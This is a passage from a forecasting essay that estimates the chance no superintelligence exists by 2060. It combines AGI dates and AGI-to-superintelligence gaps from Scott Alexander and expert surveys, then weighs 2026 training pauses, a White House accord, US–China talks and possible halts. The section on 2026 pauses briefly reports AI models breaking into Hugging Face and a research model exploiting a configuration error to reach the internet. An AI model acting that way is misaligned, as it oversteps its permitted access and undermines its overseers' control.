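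The AI Futures Project's revisions have a similar limit. Its forecasters moved some dates later in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026, mostly because of evidence about the speed of AI research in the next few years. If the yearly chance of building superintelligence is constant, moving the median from 2031 to 2029 reduces the chance that it is still missing in 2060 from 1% to almost nothing. If the yearly chance falls with each failure, the same move reduces it from 13% to 8%. If a forecaster's 2060 figure comes mainly from the chance that the whole approach is wrong, it may not change at all.

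## Combining the estimates and allowing for interruptions

A forecaster who has a range of dates for AGI and a range of lengths for the gap between AGI and superintelligence can combine them into one probability for 2060. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AGI arrives in 2040 and an 80% chance that the gap is shorter than 20 years. The year 2040 then adds 5% × 80% = 4% to the chance of superintelligence before the deadline. Adding up all the years gives

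P(ASI before 2060) = Σ P(AGI arrives in year t) × P(gap < 2060 − t)

where t runs from 2027 to 2059. Whatever is left out of 100% is the chance that superintelligence is still missing.

### Scott Alexander's numbers

Scott Alexander's June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten has enough numbers to fill in the formula. He gives AGI, meaning AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives two versions of the gap:

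| Threshold | 25% chance the gap is under | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius: AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Century: AI that could produce a century's worth of technology in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The results below are arithmetic on his numbers, and he might not endorse them as a forecast. They rest on four assumptions:

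- "By 2027" means by the end of 2027, and likewise for the other years.
- Between the points he gives, the yearly chance of success is constant.
- After his last point, the yearly chance is half what it was just before. For AGI it falls from about 6% to 3% after 2045, because he attributes the very late dates mainly to the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".
- The length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

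| AGI arrives | Chance | Genius gap runs past the deadline | Adds to total | Century gap runs past the deadline | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 7% | 1.7% | 34% | 8.5% |
| 2028–2034 | 25% | 9% | 2.1% | 36% | 9.0% |
| 2035–2045 | 25% | 14% | 3.5% | 42% | 10.5% |
| 2046–2059 | 9% | 39% | 3.5% | 60% | 5.3% |
| Not before 2060 | 16% | | 16.1% | | 16.1% |
| No superintelligence before 2060 | | | 27% | | 49% |

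For the genius threshold, more than half of the 27% comes from AGI not arriving at all. For the century threshold, about two-thirds of the 49% comes from scenarios where AGI arrives but the more powerful machine doesn't follow in time.

In Alexander's most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and the century machine in the late 2030s. But his probabilities still imply about an even chance that no such machine will exist in 2060.

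The third assumption matters most. If the yearly chances never fell, the genius result would be 19%. If the last quarter of each distribution meant "never", it would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or 44%. His quartiles are equally consistent with both cases, because they don't determine what happens in the last quarter.

The fourth assumption looks doubtful, because Alexander expects that some of the problems that could delay AGI would also lengthen the gap. But halving the gap for AGI built before 2035 and doubling it for AGI built later would raise the genius result only from 27% to 28%.

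### Faster and slower inputs

For a later AGI date, we can use the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and about 53% by 2060. For a longer gap between AGI and superintelligence, we can use the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who gave a 10% chance of vastly better AI within two years of human-level AI and 60% within 30 years.

The faster AGI date comes from Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, who gave an 80% chance that an automated coder would exist by January 2035. The calculation assumes AGI arrives at the same time as the automated coder and adds a 5% yearly chance after January 2035. The faster gap has a median of one year. The table uses Alexander's gap for the genius threshold.

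| | Faster gap | Alexander's gap | Slower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AGI | 6% | 15% | 48% |
| Alexander's AGI | 17% | 27% | 58% |
| Slower AGI | 49% | 59% | 80% |

The faster set gives a 6% chance of no superintelligence before 2060, and the slower set gives 80%. Starting from Alexander's 27%, changing only the AGI date gives 15% with the faster value and 59% with the slower one. Changing only the gap between AGI and superintelligence gives 17% and 58%, so the two inputs matter about equally. In both cases the slower value adds about 30 percentage points, while the faster value removes only about ten. Working out whether either stage could take decades would therefore improve a forecast for 2060 much more than working out whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2033.

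The longer gap deserves less trust than the later AGI date because it includes manual work and fits poorly with the researchers' other answers. If their estimate of the gap is too long, the AGI date matters more than the gap.

Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth may be exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that a mean or median may not help much with decisions. The nine cells, for example, range from 6% to 80%, and their average of about 40% only reflects the choice of inputs.

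### The pauses of 2026

All these results assume that people keep trying to build superintelligence. Alexander's numbers explicitly exclude an international pause and catastrophes such as nuclear war. Several events in 2026 tested that assumption.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the first pause, which came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. When the company announced the pause in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, it stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier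 AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying this was 11 days after the pause began.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower gains in capability, though he expected that progress would "still seem fast" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The delay was still in force in early December. He argued that six weeks is a lot in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

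UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The company has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Over ten generations of models, a 14-day wait adds up to 20 weeks and a 90-day wait to about two and a half years.

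UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic has continued, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would matter for this forecast only if it stopped companies from building systems far better than the best people, which is the threshold for superintelligence.

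The critic thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. This seems right for this forecast, because both companies paused to make further training safer and neither said it would stop trying to build superintelligence.

Even if the pauses became routine, they would have a small effect. A company that lost six weeks every year from 2027 through 2059 would lose about 3.8 years in total. On Alexander's numbers, that would raise the chance of no superintelligence from 27% to about 31%.

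### The accord and the US–China dialogue

Governments have done less to slow development than the companies have. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised controls on their models, internal teams to check the controls, outside auditors, and board committees to review the results, but none of these promises limits how capable a model may become. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism.

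The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to putting minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to have met by then.

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed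 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this.

Trump says the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The condition of continued effort therefore still holds as of early December 2026, but the dialogue gives the two governments a channel they could use to negotiate a treaty later.

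### What a longer halt would do

Suppose all progress stops at the start of 2030 and later resumes exactly where it left off. A five-year halt has the same effect as moving the deadline from 2060 to 2055, and a 20-year halt has the same effect as moving it to 2040. Alexander's numbers then give these chances of no superintelligence before 2060:

| Threshold | No halt | Five-year halt | Twenty-year halt |
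|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | 27% | 32% | 58% |
| Century | 49% | 54% | 72% |

The 20-year halt is four times as long as the five-year halt but adds about six times as much to the genius result, because it removes the 2040s and 2050s. The five-year halt would leave most of those years available for development.

A total freeze is an extreme assumption. During a ban on large training runs, researchers could keep publishing better algorithms and chips could keep getting cheaper, so progress might be faster after the ban than before it. If work continued at half speed for 20 years, ten years of progress would be lost, and the genius result would be 38%.

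### Treaties, wars and funding collapses

A treaty that holds training to a slow agreed rate for decades breaks the condition, as a long ban does, because the law would be limiting the effort. Alexander prefers a slow rate, with each country monitoring the other's data centres, to a complete stop. He thinks a good agreement could gain 20 to 50 years, but that technology would eventually make it too easy for small groups elsewhere to race ahead.

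He gives a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a well-designed pause if the United States approached China today, but a 40% chance that such a pause happens at some point before people can no longer stop AI. An AI disaster could frighten governments into a pause, or a different American administration could pursue one.

If there were a 40% chance of a 20-year freeze starting in 2030, the overall chance of no superintelligence would be

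0.6 × 27% + 0.4 × 58% ≈ 39%

If progress slowed to half speed instead of stopping, the overall figure would be about 31%. Both figures probably overstate the effect of Alexander's 40%, because some of the pauses he has in mind would begin after 2030, perhaps even after AI had passed the genius threshold.

The possibility of a treaty also complicates the conditional forecast. The longer superintelligence takes, the more time governments have to agree on a halt. The possible futures in which effort continues until it succeeds or until 2060 therefore include a disproportionate number in which superintelligence comes early.

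Suppose the chance of a lasting halt is 1% a year. A history that would otherwise have had no superintelligence by 2060 must avoid a halt for 33 years, which has a 72% chance. If the successful histories take 12 years on average, they have about an 89% chance of avoiding one. The chance of no superintelligence among uninterrupted histories is then

(0.27 × 0.72)/(0.27 × 0.72 + 0.73 × 0.89) ≈ 23%

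The estimate is 27% if nothing could interrupt the work and 23% if interruptions were possible but none happened. People who ask about "continued effort" usually seem to mean the first case. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, could cut the supply for years. The condition would still hold if companies kept their funding and went on working with the chips they had. New chip factories take four to five years to build, so if other countries could still get the equipment, the five-year halt is a reasonable upper limit on the delay. A 25% chance of such a war would then add only about one percentage point to the genius result.

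A nuclear war that destroyed the industrial economy would be a civilisational disaster, so it would break the condition. When Alexander considered the risks of a 30-year pause, he gave a 5% chance that humanity would destroy itself with nuclear weapons and another 5% for bioweapons, but said he had made the numbers up. A 10% chance of disaster would add at most about seven percentage points to the overall figure, even if the disaster always came before superintelligence.

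A collapse in funding is harder to classify. In the 1970s, the British and American governments cut support for AI after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. In the late 1980s, companies lost interest in expert systems (programs that applied hand-written rules), and the market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed. Research continued through both slumps, which became known as AI winters, but with less money and fewer people.

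The condition would still hold if disappointing results caused another AI winter. A winter caused by an unrelated financial crisis is less clear, but such a crisis isn't a ban, a voluntary halt or a civilisational disaster, so the condition would hold then too. A ten-year winter in which work continued at a quarter of its normal speed would delay progress by 7.5 years and raise the genius result to about 35%.

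### Errors in combining forecasts

Adding the full effect of a winter to Alexander's 27% would be wrong, though, because he already moved his AGI dates later to allow for the chance that AI "hits some kind of wall", and a winter is the most likely result of hitting one. He also allowed for a shortage of compute from about 2028, so lowering his later yearly chances for slower compute growth would count the same shortage twice.

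The expert panel's implied 47% chance of no AGI before 2060 already includes scenarios with a ban or a war, so a forecaster who adjusts it separately for a possible treaty counts that possibility twice.

Leaving out "never" causes errors in the opposite direction. A forecaster who forgets that the panel's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100 gets a 33% chance of no AGI before 2060 instead of 47%.

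Errors also arise when a forecaster takes the AGI date from one source and the gap to superintelligence from another that defines AGI differently. The panel's AGI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly everything non-physical. Alexander's gap starts at an easier milestone, doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so part of it may already have passed when the panel's AGI arrives. The 59% in the earlier table combines the two, so it is probably somewhat too high. Sentinel's forecasters gave dates for superintelligence itself, so adding any gap to them would be a mistake.

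The genius threshold is also easier to meet than Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence. Alexander allows a separate AI for each field and doesn't require a comparison with tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Someone who uses the stricter definition should expect a result above 27%, all else being equal.

### If 2035 or 2040 arrives without AGI

A forecaster who reaches 2035 without AGI can remove every history in which it came earlier. On Alexander's numbers, 50% of the original probability remains. The histories with no AGI by then and no superintelligence before 2060 account for 3.5% + 3.5% + 16.1% = 23.1%. The revised chance on the genius threshold is

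P(no ASI before 2060 | no AGI before 2035) = 23.1%/50% ≈ 46%

By the start of 2040, about 36.5% of the original probability would remain. Histories without superintelligence before 2060 would account for 21.5% of the original probability, or about 59% of what remained.

| Situation | No AGI before 2060 | No superintelligence before 2060 (genius threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 16% | 27% |
| No AGI by the start of 2035 | 32% | 46% |
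| No AGI by the start of 2040 | 44% | 59% |

The estimate rises because less time remains for AGI to arrive and for superintelligence to follow, and because a larger share of the remaining probability lies in the slow years after 2045. Neither reason is separate evidence, so the forecaster shouldn't raise the 46% again on the grounds that "AI has failed for another eight years".

However, someone in 2035 will know much more than whether AGI has arrived. Suppose AI stopped improving in 2030 despite record spending, and that such a stall is three times as likely if superintelligence isn't built before 2060 as if it is. The odds of 46:54 become 138:54, and the chance of no superintelligence rises to 72%. If AI instead does 80% of knowledge-work jobs and is still improving steadily, that evidence might be three times as likely if superintelligence is built before 2060 as if it isn't. The odds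 then become 46:162, and the chance of no superintelligence falls to 22%, which is lower than today's 27% even though AGI hasn't arrived by 2035.

The reason for the delay matters too. If governments banned large training runs from 2029 to 2034, the absence of AGI in 2035 would be little evidence that AGI is hard, because researchers would have had only a few normal years to build it. The lost years would still lower the chance of building it by 2060, since only 25 years would remain.

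A forecaster also has to revise the estimate if AGI arrives and superintelligence doesn't follow. Suppose AGI appears at the start of 2031 and nine years pass without AI that exceeds the top geniuses. Alexander's numbers give a 28% chance of a gap longer than nine years and an 8% chance of one longer than 29, so the chance that superintelligence is still missing in 2060 would be 8%/28%, or about 30%. That is about half the 59% chance for a world that reaches 2040 without AGI, even though neither world has superintelligence by then.
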